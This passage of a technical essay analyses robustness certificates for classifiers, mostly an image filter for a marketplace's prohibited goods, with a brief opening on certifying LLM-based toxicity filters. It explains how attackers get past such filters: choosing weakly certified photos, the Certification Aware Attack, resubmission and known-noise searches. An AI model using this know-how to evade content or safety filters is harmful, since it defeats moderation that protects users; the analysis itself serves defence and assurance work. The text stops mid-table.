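*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) certifies a region inside the filter instead of a set of texts. A filter of this kind turns a text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and flags the text if a weighted sum of them is high enough. Kezins and colleagues computed the activations of 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them. Because the score is a weighted sum, its lowest value in the box is at a corner, which a short calculation can find. If the filter flags that corner, it flags every point in the box.

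None of the three filters they tested passed, whether they used one box or several smaller ones. This doesn't prove that a harmful text can get through, because the corner may not correspond to any text, and there is no way to convert it into one. They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated what share of each distribution the filter would flag. At the standard threshold, the shares were 90%, 80% and 55%. These would be detection rates only for texts drawn at random from the distribution, and attackers don't choose texts at random.

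A region of activations can include reworded requests, since texts with similar meanings often have similar activations. Using a region adds the assumption that unseen harmful texts also fall inside it, which has to be tested because the proof covers only the filter's last step. For the largest filter, based on Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained 23% of 100 held-out harmful texts, and the best cloud contained 97%.

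## From certified test inputs to the inputs met in operation

A certificate for one photo stays true as long as the filter stays the same. Certified accuracy is calculated from a sample of test photos, but the marketplace's claim covers photos that sellers have not yet uploaded. The test figure is a reliable estimate for those photos only if the sample is large enough and resembles the live uploads.

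### Sampling error

Cohen and colleagues classified correctly and certified 49% of 500 ImageNet photos at a radius of 0.5. If the 500 are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is

0.49 ± 1.96·√(0.49·0.51/500) = 0.49 ± 0.044

so the figure for all such photos probably lies between 45% and 53%. The 49% is also slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked the best noise level for each radius on the same 500 photos.

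The certification procedure adds an error of its own, since each run may issue a false certificate with a probability of up to alpha. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figures "approximate" and give a correction. Suppose Y of m test photos receive the right label and a certificate. With a probability of at least 1 − ρ, the share of the m photos on which the smoothed classifier really is correct and robust is at least

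(1/(1 − α))·(Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m))

The subtracted α is the highest share of false certificates to expect, and the last two terms allow for the actual share exceeding it by chance. With α and ρ both at 0.001, the 49% falls to 48.0%. This correction is small next to the sampling error, and Cohen and colleagues leave it out of their main results. It covers only the random noise, so the 48.0% applies only to those 500 photos. Allowing for sampling error as well, the company could claim about 44% for new photos with 95% confidence.

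False certificates matter more when the company certifies live uploads. If sellers upload 5,000 photos of prohibited goods a day, an alpha of 0.001 permits up to five false certificates a day on average, and the operator's claim allows only ten accepted photos. Reducing alpha to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius slightly, from 1.9 to 1.8 with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies.

Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes far more test photos. If the filter fails on each independent photo with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n photos is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 photos without a failure. If the filter fails on one photo, the company needs about 47,000 in total.

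The operator's claim allows one accepted photo of prohibited goods per 100,000 uploads, which would take 300,000 random uploads to test. Testing only on photos of prohibited goods needs fewer photos. If a million uploads include 5,000 such photos, the claim allows ten of them to be accepted, or 0.2%, and about 1,500 test photos without a failure are enough to support that rate. But the operator then has to assume that the number stays near 5,000 per million, even though sellers control how many they upload.

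### When live uploads differ from the test photos

These calculations assume that test photos and live uploads come from the same distribution. Curated test sets often violate this assumption. Dong and colleagues point out that developers usually collect balanced data so that a model does well on every class. Suppose the filter correctly certifies 99.9% of permitted goods and 90% of prohibited ones. Its certified accuracy is 95% on a balanced test set and 99.85% on live uploads of which 0.5% are prohibited, although the filter is equally easy to attack in both cases. The company should therefore report certified accuracy separately for each class.

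Rare conditions are hard to test even with a representative sample, because few test photos show them. If 60 of the test photos were taken under coloured lamps and the filter handled all 60, the company can conclude only that the filter fails on fewer than 5% of such photos.

The inputs also drift over time. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, discuss a car component that must recognise stop signs on German roads. The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Since nobody can test representatively on everything outside the intended scope, they count every such input as a failure:

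p ≤ p_test·(1 − p_out) + p_out

p_test is the upper limit on the failure rate from the test, and p_out is the share of inputs outside the scope. The target is a failure rate of 0.2% with 99.99% confidence. To meet it in a test with 100,000 photos of stop signs, the component must miss fewer than 149. If p_out is 0.05%, p_test has to be 0.15%, which allows only about 105 misses.

The value of p_out comes from past driving data and expert judgement, since it usually cannot be estimated from statistics alone. That may work for cars, which cross borders for reasons unrelated to the classifier. But a seller who learns that the filter has never been given photos taken under coloured lamps can use such lamps for all his photos, which puts every upload outside the scope.

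### Weighting small regions by how often they occur

The reliability model of Dong and colleagues estimates λ, the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong, in four steps:

1. Divide the input space into small cells, so small that all inputs in a cell should share one true label.
2. Estimate Op_i, the probability that an operational input falls into cell i, by smoothing over the inputs collected so far.
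3. Estimate λ_i, the share of cell i that the model misclassifies, by testing random points in the cell.
4. Add up the results: λ = Op_1·λ_1 + Op_2·λ_2 + … + Op_m·λ_m.

A cell full of errors therefore matters little if inputs hardly ever fall into it. Dong and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points in a square, each point described by two numbers:

| Data | Cells | Test error | Estimated λ |
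|---|---|---|---|
| Industry challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse synthetic data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense synthetic data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points come from the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, both percentages estimate the same probability. On the sparse data, however, the test error is almost ten times λ. Dong and colleagues attribute such gaps to the robustness of the model. A different cause seems likely to me to matter at least as much: 

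many cells contain no collected data, and for those the method takes the majority vote of the model's own predictions as the true label. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method records no error there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where such failure regions exist.

For the challenge data, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper confidence limit of 0.4899%, but its formula gives that limit only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the limit is 0.88%.

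The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimate the profile in that compressed space and test a random selection of cells. Adversarial training lowered the estimated λ on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and for a simulated underwater vehicle. For a ground robot that detects traffic signs, it cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the results suggested that such a large loss can reduce overall reliability.

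A robustness certificate can replace the random tests in a cell. If it covers the whole cell and the label is right, λ_i is zero. If it covers only part of the cell, the safe choice is to count the uncertified part as failures, but in high dimensions that part is nearly the whole cell. For a CIFAR-10 photo, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ∞ ball with 99% of the cell's radius fills only 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10^-14, of the cell.

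The CIFAR-10 cells have a radius of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, which is three times the usual certified radius. The MNIST cells have a radius of 0.3, at which the judges in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment gave a new label to 21% of the automated examples. Random points in a cell seldom change the label in this way, so the effect on λ may be small, although an attacker doesn't pick points at random.

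The average in step 4 does not hold if an attacker chooses the base input. Suppose photos taken under coloured lamps make up 0.1% of uploads and the filter misclassifies half of them. They add only 0.05 percentage points to λ, but a seller who uses such a lamp gets half of their photos accepted. Against such an attacker, the guarantee holds only for fully certified cells.

### Accuracy under a bounded shift

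The company can avoid estimating the live distribution by assuming that it lies within some distance of the test distribution and bounding the accuracy for every distribution within that distance. The bound depends heavily on how the company measures distance.

#### Small changes to many photos

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, ε. This is the smallest average distance within pairs that any pairing of the test photos with the live photos can achieve. Two photos with different true labels count as infinitely far apart.

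The classifier adds random noise to each photo and classifies a single noisy copy, with no majority vote. With normally distributed noise,

live accuracy ≥ test accuracy − ψ(ε), where ψ(ε) = 2·Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

If two photos are a distance t apart, their noise clouds overlap enough that the probability of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(t). Averaged over all pairs, the difference is therefore at most the average of ψ(t). Because the curve ψ flattens as t grows, this average is at most ψ of the average distance, which is ψ(ε).

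With σ = 0.5 and an average change of 0.14, accuracy drops by at most 11 percentage points. This bound covers both natural changes and deliberate attacks, even if the attacker changes some photos more than others. Certifying the whole distribution takes roughly as many samples as an ordinary smoothing certificate for one photo.

Kumar and colleagues measure the distance in pixels and also by the size of a colour, hue or brightness shift. In the second case, they use random shifts of the same kind as the noise. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy for small hue shifts almost matched the accuracy they measured for a network trained on such noise.

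The guarantee is too weak to support the marketplace's claim because prohibited goods are rare. Suppose sellers change 5,000 photos a day by a distance of 4 each and leave the other 995,000 uploads alone. The average change across all million uploads is 0.02, and ψ(0.02) is 1.6%, or 16,000 photos. The guarantee would therefore still hold if the filter accepted all 5,000 changed photos.

The certificate also gives no protection when sellers can freely choose the base input. New photos of the goods are usually far from the old ones in pixels, which makes ψ close to 1. If sellers upload a larger share of prohibited goods, some photos have to be paired with photos of another class, and the distance becomes infinite. The company can avoid this infinite distance by certifying each class separately.

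Sinha and colleagues published an earlier certificate in 2018 that also uses the Wasserstein distance. According to *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022), it requires a smooth network with a known bound on how fast its gradients change. This requirement is practical only for small networks, and the largest dataset in the 2018 experiments was MNIST.

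#### A different mix of photos

Weber and colleagues need no such bound. They treat the model as a black box, and their method scales to large ImageNet networks. They use the Hellinger distance H, which compares how often each photo occurs under two distributions p and q:

H² = 1 − Σ √(p(z)·q(z))

H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no photo in common. The proof treats the square roots of p and q as vectors of length one, so 1 − H² is the cosine of the angle between them. For an error rate e on the test distribution and a distance of at most ρ, their bound simplifies to

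live error ≤ sin²(a + b), where sin a = √e and cos b = 1 − ρ²

as long as a + b is at most 90 degrees. In the worst case, the photos that the filter gets wrong simply become more common.

Suppose the company has shown an error rate of at most 0.2% on photos of prohibited goods. At a distance of 0.1, the bound rises to 3.4%, which allows about 170 accepted photos a day instead of ten. A distance of 0.1 is not extreme, since one kind of photo growing from 1% of the total to 5.7% is enough to cause it.

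Weber and colleagues also give a version for finite samples. It cannot be right as printed, because when ρ is zero it reduces to the sample average, with no allowance for sampling error. The company can instead compute an upper confidence limit for e and put that into the formula above, as in the example.

The two distances suit different kinds of drift. If new software recompresses every upload slightly, the Wasserstein distance is small, but the Hellinger distance may be 1 because no old photo recurs exactly. If 5% of uploads are of an entirely new kind, the Hellinger distance can be as low as 0.16, while the Wasserstein distance may be large. For both distances, the company needs other evidence to justify the limit.

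If a seller uploads only photos that the filter gets wrong, his uploads are at the far end of the Hellinger range. The bound covers them only once ρ is large enough, and by then it has reached 100%.

### Guarantees on average over inputs

Zargarbashi and colleagues use conformal calibration to set the threshold of their quick test, described earlier. This method turns counts on a sample into a guarantee about the next input.

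The sample needs no labels, but its photos must be exchangeable with the future unmodified photo, meaning that every ordering of these photos together is equally likely. If the model has never seen the future photo, the company must also keep the sample out of the training data.

A false approval is a photo that passes the quick test although an attacker has changed its prediction. If the unmodified photo has a full certificate, no change within the radius can do this. The company can therefore calibrate as follows:

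1. Compute full certificates for n unmodified photos.
2. Run the quick test on one noisy copy of each and count the photos that pass without having a full certificate. Call this number k.
3. Choose the loosest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) stays below a target.

The added 1 treats the future photo as a failure, to be safe. If nobody altered photos, the target could be the permitted false-approval rate itself, here 5%. To allow for an attacker who moves the photo by up to r, Zargarbashi and colleagues use the smoothing bound to lower the target to

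Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

With r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7%. With 999 calibration photos, at most 26 may pass without a full certificate.

The company could also compute the full certificate whenever a photo fails the quick test. On ImageNet, this approved 72.35% of photos with an average of 829 runs of the network, compared with 70.06% and 2,000 runs for the full procedure alone. The extra 2.29 percentage points are photos that passed the quick test but would not have received a full certificate, and this share is below the 2.7% target.

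The 5% limit is an average over photos. It would hold if every photo had a 5% chance of false approval, or if 95% of photos had no chance and the other 5% were always falsely approved. In the second case, a seller who finds one of those photos will succeed every time. The confidence parameter of an ordinary smoothing certificate instead limits the chance of a false certificate separately for each photo, over fresh random noise. The 5% is also an average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate.

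For the marketplace, 5% of all uploads is 50,000 photos a day, ten times the number that show prohibited goods. Calibrating only on photos of prohibited goods would help. A limit of 0.2% on those photos requires at least 1,260 of them, none of which passes the quick test without a full certificate.

The guarantee holds if a seller alters a photo within the radius, since only the unmodified photo has to be exchangeable with the sample. It fails if the seller also chooses which photo to start from, because that photo is then no longer exchangeable with the sample. A full certificate for the same photo would still hold.

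### Rechecking as conditions change

These guarantees depend on the current mix of uploads, so the company has to repeat its measurements. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously from live data and watching for sudden changes. But an ordinary confidence interval is valid for only one look at the data. If the company checks every day and stops as soon as the result is good, its chance of a false conclusion grows with each check.

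Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) address this problem for robots in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. Their robot keeps a safety margin to allow for errors in its model of its own motion. It starts with a large margin known to be safe and switches to a smaller one when the data support it.

To certify a smaller margin, the method tests the hypothesis that errors exceed that margin at least 10% of the time. It keeps a score that starts at 1. In the paper's example, it multiplies the score by 1.05 after each step with an error within the margin and by 0.55 after each step with an error above it. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks it. A run of 62 steps with errors within the margin is enough to reach 20 and certify the margin.

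The method concerns control margins, but its arithmetic would also work for auditing the marketplace's filter. Moderators could draw random uploads of prohibited goods and record whether the filter flags each one. To show a failure rate below 0.2% with a comparable setting, they would need about 3,000 photos without a failure, twice as many as in a single test with a fixed sample size. But they could check the score after every photo, and one failure would only halve the score.

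The steps don't have to be independent, which matters for a robot whose movements affect its later data and for sellers who react to the filter. But a certificate of this kind shows only that the risk was below the limit at some point in the past. Trakas and colleagues therefore test against a stricter limit than they need and keep the difference as a buffer. This requires a bound on how much the risk can rise afterwards. For a robot, such a bound may follow from how quickly its surroundings change. The marketplace has no such bound, because a seller can switch to a new kind of photo overnight.

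## Attackers who pick the inputs with the weakest certificates

A seller doesn't need the filter to fail on a typical photo. One weak photo is enough, and the seller can take hundreds and use only the most promising. Suppose that for a fraction c of all photos of prohibited goods, the filter answers "flag" with a certificate at the required radius. If the seller takes m independent photos, the probability that every one of them has such a certificate is

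c^m

For c = 0.99 and m = 100, this is 37%, so the seller has a 63% chance of holding at least one photo without a certificate. Raising c to 0.999 lowers that chance to 10%, but a seller who takes 1,000 photos has a 63% chance again.

The average radius is no better a guide. If the seller could rank 100 photos by certified radius and pick the one with the smallest, half the time that photo would be among the lowest 0.7% of all such photos, which have very little effect on the average.

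Photos of the same item also tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent draws. Suppose the filter certifies every photo of half the goods and 98% of the photos of the other half, so the average is still 99%. A seller whose goods are in the first half never finds an uncertified photo, while a seller whose goods are in the other half finds at least one among 100 photos 87% of the time.

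### What an uncertified photo is worth

The 63% is the chance of finding an uncertified photo, not of getting one accepted, because many uncertified photos are safe.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give figures that show how many. They both attacked and certified a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Their results divide the test photos as follows:

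| Test photos | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 23.0% |
| Right, but the attack changed the answer | 7.8% |
| Right, with neither a successful attack nor a proof | 10.8% |
| Right and certified | 58.4% |

A stronger attack might break some of the photos in the third row, but it cannot touch the fourth row without leaving the ball.

For the marketplace, suppose the uncertified 1% consists of 0.2% that the filter accepts as they are, 0.3% that a seller could disguise within the radius, and 0.5% that are safe but hard to prove safe. A seller with 100 photos then has a 39% chance of holding at least one that can get past the filter, but still has to find out which one it is. Someone with a copy of the filter can test the photos at home. Our seller has to upload them to see whether the filter accepts them, so the limits on repeated attempts apply.

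The simplest option is still the test set attack, which uses a photo that the filter already gets wrong. In the table, such photos are about three times as common as those that the perturbation attack could flip. At this small radius, a seller would therefore have more success looking for existing errors than retouching photos. If the marketplace's filter misses 0.2% of prohibited photos, the seller needs to try 500 on average to find one that it misses, and has an 18% chance of finding one in 100 tries.

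A certificate can even help the seller. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the certified ball. Slightly altered copies of the photo will therefore also get through, and blocking exact duplicates of a known bad photo won't stop them.

### How radii vary across photos and classes

Cohen and colleagues plot certified accuracy against radius, with one curve for each noise level. When a curve falls slowly, some photos have much larger radii than others. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also gives the figures for the worst of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for two networks, one trained on noisy photos and one trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier.

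| ℓ2 radius | Noise training, all classes | Noise training, worst class | Attack training, all classes | Attack training, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59.4% | 36% | 59.6% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 54.6% | 26% | 54.0% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 14% | 45.4% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% | 31.0% | 2% |

With noise training, 23% of the photos had a correct prediction and a radius of at least 1.0, while 41% had a wrong prediction or a radius below 0.12. Training on attacks raised the overall figure at radius 1.0 by nearly eight percentage points, but the worst class gained nothing at that radius and did worse at the smaller ones. A company that compared only the overall figures at radius 0.5 or 1.0 would choose the network trained on attacks, but a seller who can choose the class would probably also prefer to face that network.

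The class figures are rough because Jin and colleagues used 50 test photos per class. The 14% is seven photos, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 27%, and picking the lowest of ten classes biases the figure somewhat downward. But other studies found the same pattern. According to *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers have high certified error on cats and dogs and low certified error on cars and ships.

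More noise makes the differences larger. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at seven noise levels, four of which appear here:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean radius, correct photos | Mean radius, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
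| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

In the last column, a wrong prediction counts as a radius of zero. If the marketplace chose σ by the mean radius of correctly classified photos, it would pick 3.00, where the classifier misclassifies almost every photo of one class.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the shape of the classes. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and one class lies between −1 and 1 with another class on both sides. Near the edges of the interval, noise often pushes inputs into the other class. At σ = 1.2, the smoothed classifier returns the inner class only between −0.8 and 0.8. Above a σ of about 1.48, it never returns the inner class, even if the base classifier is perfect. Training on noisy inputs doesn't necessarily prevent this. If photos of prohibited goods form a small region surrounded by permitted ones, smoothing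 will tend to turn "flag" into "accept".

Some researchers also use certified radii to compare groups of inputs. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses each input's smoothing radius as a proxy for its distance to the decision boundary. But the radius is only a lower bound on that distance, so a group with small radii may be easier to attack or just harder to certify.

### The Certification Aware Attack

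An attacker who knows the radii can use them for more than choosing a photo. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses them to find small adversarial changes:

1. While the classifier still gives the original answer, compute the certified radius at the current image. No image inside that ball can be adversarial, so jump just beyond it, in the direction that most reduces the leading class's advantage.
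2. Once the answer changes, compute the radius of the wrong answer. Every image inside this ball is adversarial too, so move back towards the original by slightly less than the radius.
3. Repeat the second step to make the change smaller still.

In the earlier GhostCert example, the attack changed a photo by 4 and obtained a radius of 1.23 for the wrong class. In the second step, an attacker who knew this radius could move the photo back toward the original by almost 1.23, leaving it about 2.8 away, and be practically certain that the classifier would still get it wrong.

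Cullen, Liu and colleagues report that their attack found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change by more than 10%. The 74% seems to mean percentage points. In the detailed results, the attack found the smallest change for 63% to 97% of the photos compared, 28 to 94 percentage points ahead of the next best attack in each setting.

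The gain varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the new attack's median change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, the standard gradient attack. On ImageNet the medians were 1.14 and 2.05, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of the photos, while PGD succeeded on 82%. At σ = 1.0 the success rates were 52% and 91%. Each median covers only that attack's successes, so part of the gain on ImageNet may come from the new attack succeeding on easier photos.

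Our seller doesn't need the smallest change, so on these ImageNet results, a seller with the same access would do better with PGD unless speed mattered. The new attack took about 4.5 seconds per photo at σ = 0.5, and PGD took 51 seconds.

The attacker in these experiments can compute gradients and knows the noise level σ when attacking smoothed classifiers. An approximate σ may be enough, since in some experiments the attack still did better than other attacks when it overestimated σ by 50%. The attacker has full access to gradients, predictions and certificates when attacking a network certified with interval bounds.

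### Whether to keep radii secret

Cullen, Liu and colleagues conclude that companies should treat certificates as highly confidential. Hiding only the radius would not be enough, because an attacker can calculate it from the class probabilities and σ. The company would have to release only the predicted class. In a later position paper, Cullen, Montague and colleagues also recommend showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

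The experiments don't test whether withholding the radii works, which Cullen, Liu and colleagues leave to future work. An attacker who has the network and σ can compute every radius, so publishing the radii gives that attacker nothing new. Secrecy could plausibly help against an attacker like our seller, who sees only whether a photo appears in the listings. With the radii, the seller could rank 100 photos before altering any of them, and check after each edit whether the photo had moved closer to the boundary.

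A security claim that relies on secret radii must also assume that nobody leaks or reconstructs them, and Cullen, Liu and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could train a substitute model.

Secrecy also makes the claim harder to check. If the marketplace published only its overall certified accuracy, nobody outside could see that the figure for one class was 2%. But the company can withhold the radius of each upload, which honest sellers have little use for, and give an auditor the figures for each class in confidence. In the security argument, I would still assume that sellers know the radii, and treat secrecy as an extra obstacle for them.

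### Reporting the weakest group

Reporting the worst class instead of the average covers a seller who chooses which goods to sell, but not one who chooses the photo, because the figure for each class is an average over its photos. The company can divide the goods into narrower groups, but each group needs its own test photos. Showing a failure rate below 0.2% took about 1,500 photos without a failure. To show this for 50 kinds of goods, with 95% confidence that all 50 limits hold, the company needs about 3,450 photos of each, or more than 170,000 in total.

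The company can also try to raise certified accuracy on the worst class. Jin and colleagues fine-tune the network with a penalty based on its confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for each other class. They prove a bound on the worst class's error that grows with the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which the penalty reduces. For the noise-trained network at radius 0.5, certified accuracy on the worst class rose from 14% to 20%, while overall certified accuracy fell from 41.4% to 41.2%. The gain is three photos out of 50, so its size is very uncertain, though the worst class also improved in most of the other settings they tested.

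A low quantile of the radius is closer to what a selective attacker exploits. But if wrong predictions count as zero, the 1% quantile is zero for any classifier that gets more than 1% of inputs wrong. For the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network above, even the 40% quantile is below 0.12. The measure is useful only for a very accurate filter, and the company must then choose the quantile to match the attacker. If a seller has 100 independent photos, the company would have to report the 0.05% quantile to keep the chance that any of them has a radius below the reported value to at most 5%. Establishing that quantile takes about 6,000 test photos.

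### Limiting the choice of photo

If the company knows every possible base input in advance, it can certify each one and report the smallest radius instead of an average. A shop that takes its pictures from a fixed catalogue of 20,000 products can do this. The marketplace could do the same for mass-produced goods by showing a catalogue picture instead of the seller's own, but a seller of prohibited goods could then pick the catalogue entry of a permitted product.

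For other goods, the marketplace could ask for photos from several angles, which it would choose after the seller starts the listing. The seller would then need photos that pass from every requested angle. This reduces the seller's choice of inputs, but the seller still controls the lighting, the background and the object. The extra photos also make more work for every honest seller.

### Refusing to answer near the boundary

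The remaining remedy is the earlier rule that the marketplace automatically publishes a photo only if its "accept" has a certificate. Under this rule, a photo that the filter barely flags no longer gets through after a tiny change.

Leino and colleagues turn this into a property of the whole classifier, which they call global robustness. They let the classifier F return an extra answer, ⊥, meaning that it refuses to classify. F is ε-globally-robust if, for all inputs x1 and x2 at a distance of at most ε,

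F(x1) = F(x2), or F(x1) = ⊥, or F(x2) = ⊥

Two inputs that receive different answers, neither a refusal, must therefore be more than ε apart. An ordinary classifier with more than one class cannot meet this condition, because some pairs of inputs always lie close together on opposite sides of a boundary.

Their GloRo networks meet it by refusing to answer whenever they cannot certify the answer at radius ε/2. As before, the certified balls around two photos with different answers cannot overlap, so the photos must be more than ε apart.

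The Lipschitz calculation for the two-pixel filter gave a constant of 4, so for ε = 0.2 the filter must refuse every photo with a margin between −0.4 and 0.4. The photo (0.5, 0.3) has a margin of 0.6 and still gets an answer. For ε = 0.4, the limits are −0.8 and 0.8, so the filter refuses the photo, even though the photo's true radius of 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 that the rule requires.

Global robustness covers every input rather than an average over a test distribution, so the seller cannot find a pair of photos that violates it. But the seller can still search for prohibited photos that get a certified "accept". The definition also sets no minimum distance between a refused photo and an accepted one. If the underlying filter wrongly accepts a photo but the network refuses it for lack of a certificate, a tiny change may be enough to get it accepted.

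However, the network also refuses photos it would have classified correctly. During training, GloRo networks treat ⊥ as a wrong answer for every photo, which pushes the refusal zone away from the training data, but they still refuse many natural photos. The table compares them with LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a larger network with a known Lipschitz constant, to which the same refusal rule can apply. The last column shows the share of correct answers that lack a certificate.

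| Network | Data | Radius | Accuracy without refusals | Certified accuracy | Correct answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 24% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 12% |
| GloRo | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 37% |
| LipNeXt | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 23% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 28% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 45% |

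If a system refuses to answer whenever the certified radius is below 0.14, any two inputs that get different answers are at least 0.28 apart. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 network was trained with extra generated images, which accounts for part of its lead over GloRo. The ImageNet networks have two billion parameters.

The check is fast enough to run on every upload. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photos in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours. Refusals are a bigger problem for the marketplace. Even if it refused only 12% of correct answers, as in the best row, it would need another way to handle about 120,000 harmless photos a day.

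## Repeated attempts and query limits

A seller whose photo fails can upload it again, hoping that randomized smoothing draws more favorable noise, or try a different photo. Uploading the same photo again exploits only the certificate's sampling error, which the company can make as small as it likes. By trying different photos, the seller can search for any input outside the certified set that passes, and no setting of the certification procedure limits that search.

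### Resubmitting until the sampling errs

The confidence parameter alpha limits the chance of a false certificate in one run of CERTIFY. Over k independent runs, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most

1 − (1 − α)^k

With α = 0.001 and 1,000 runs, this is 63%.

To correct for repetition, the company can divide α by k, the number of runs it expects. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each run has an error probability of at most α/k, the chance of at least one error in k runs is therefore at most k·(α/k) = α, even if the runs are not independent. For a million runs and an overall limit of 0.001, the limit for each run is 10^-9.

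The correction reduces the certified radius only slightly. When all n noisy copies get the same answer, the largest certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With 100,000 copies, cutting α from 10^-3 to 10^-9 lowers it from about 3.81σ to 3.53σ. The reduction is small because the error allowance, 1 − α^(1/n), is roughly ln(1/α)/n, and making α a million times smaller only triples the logarithm. For the earlier photo with 99,000 "flag" answers at σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 1.15 to 1.13.

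The marketplace processes 30 million uploads in 30 days. At an alpha of 10^-9, the chance of at least one false certificate in that period is at most 3%. If the company doesn't know how many runs to expect, it can set alpha to 0.001/(i(i + 1)) for run i. These alphas total at most 0.001 however long the system operates, and the 30-millionth run can still certify a radius of up to 3.34σ.

The company also has to count the runs that its own service starts. If the service reruns the prediction procedure each time it abstains, every rerun uses up more of the error allowance. In ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues, the procedure abstained on 12% of photos when it used 100 noisy copies of each photo, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

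Resubmitting gains a seller very little. Suppose σ = 0.5, the company requires a radius of 0.5, and the smoothed filter only just flags the original photo. The seller moves the photo by almost 0.5. In the worst case that the smoothing theorem allows, 84.1% of the noisy copies are then accepted. The company issues a certificate if at least about 84.5% of its 100,000 copies are accepted, which happens in about one in 1,000 uploads. If the seller moves the photo by 0.507 instead, about half of the uploads get a certificate.

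### Fixed or known noise

The calculation with α/k relies on the earlier premise that every upload gets fresh noise, which the seller cannot predict.

If the company stores one set of 100,000 noise patterns and uses it for every upload, the same photo always gets the same answer, so resubmitting it is pointless. But a photo that passes by luck will pass every time, for every seller who copies it. With fresh noise, the photo would again have at most an alpha chance of passing the next time someone submitted it.

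A seller who knows the stored noise and has a copy of the filter can search for such a lucky photo on their own computer. A limit on uploads doesn't prevent this search, because the seller uploads only the final photo.

To keep the guarantee with known noise, the company has to divide alpha by the number of photos the seller could possibly choose. A 32 by 32 colour photo has 256^3072 possible versions. With 100,000 copies and a total alpha of 0.001, the largest radius falls from 3.8σ to about 1.0σ. A 224 by 224 photo has 256^150,528 versions, so the company would need more than 1.2 million copies to certify a radius above zero, even if the vote were unanimous.

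Noise that is fresh each time can still be predictable or faulty. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) considers an attacker with access to the random number generator, who either replaces the noise distribution or alters the generator's output bits. The attacker can raise the certified radius, which makes a photo look safer than it is, or lower it, which makes the company waste computing time on more samples.

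Exact verification, bound propagation and Lipschitz margins produce certificates without sampling, so they need no assumption about noise. Running one of these methods twice on the same input gives the same result.

### Trying different photos

A deterministic certificate, like a sampled one, does not cover photos outside the certified ball. If the seller switches to such a photo, it might get through even if alpha is zero.

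Suppose the filter accepts a fraction p of the prohibited photos that sellers try. If the attempts are independent, a seller who makes k of them gets at least one photo accepted with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.2% and ten uploads a day over 30 days, this is 45%. But one seller's attempts are rarely independent, since they show the same goods and the seller learns from the answers. The table compares three cases for a seller with 300 attempts. In each case, a seller who has not yet learned anything succeeds in 0.2% of attempts on average.

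| How the attempts are related | Chance of at least one acceptance | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 45% | 0.6 |
| One seller in 500 always succeeds, the others never do | 0.2% | 0.6 |
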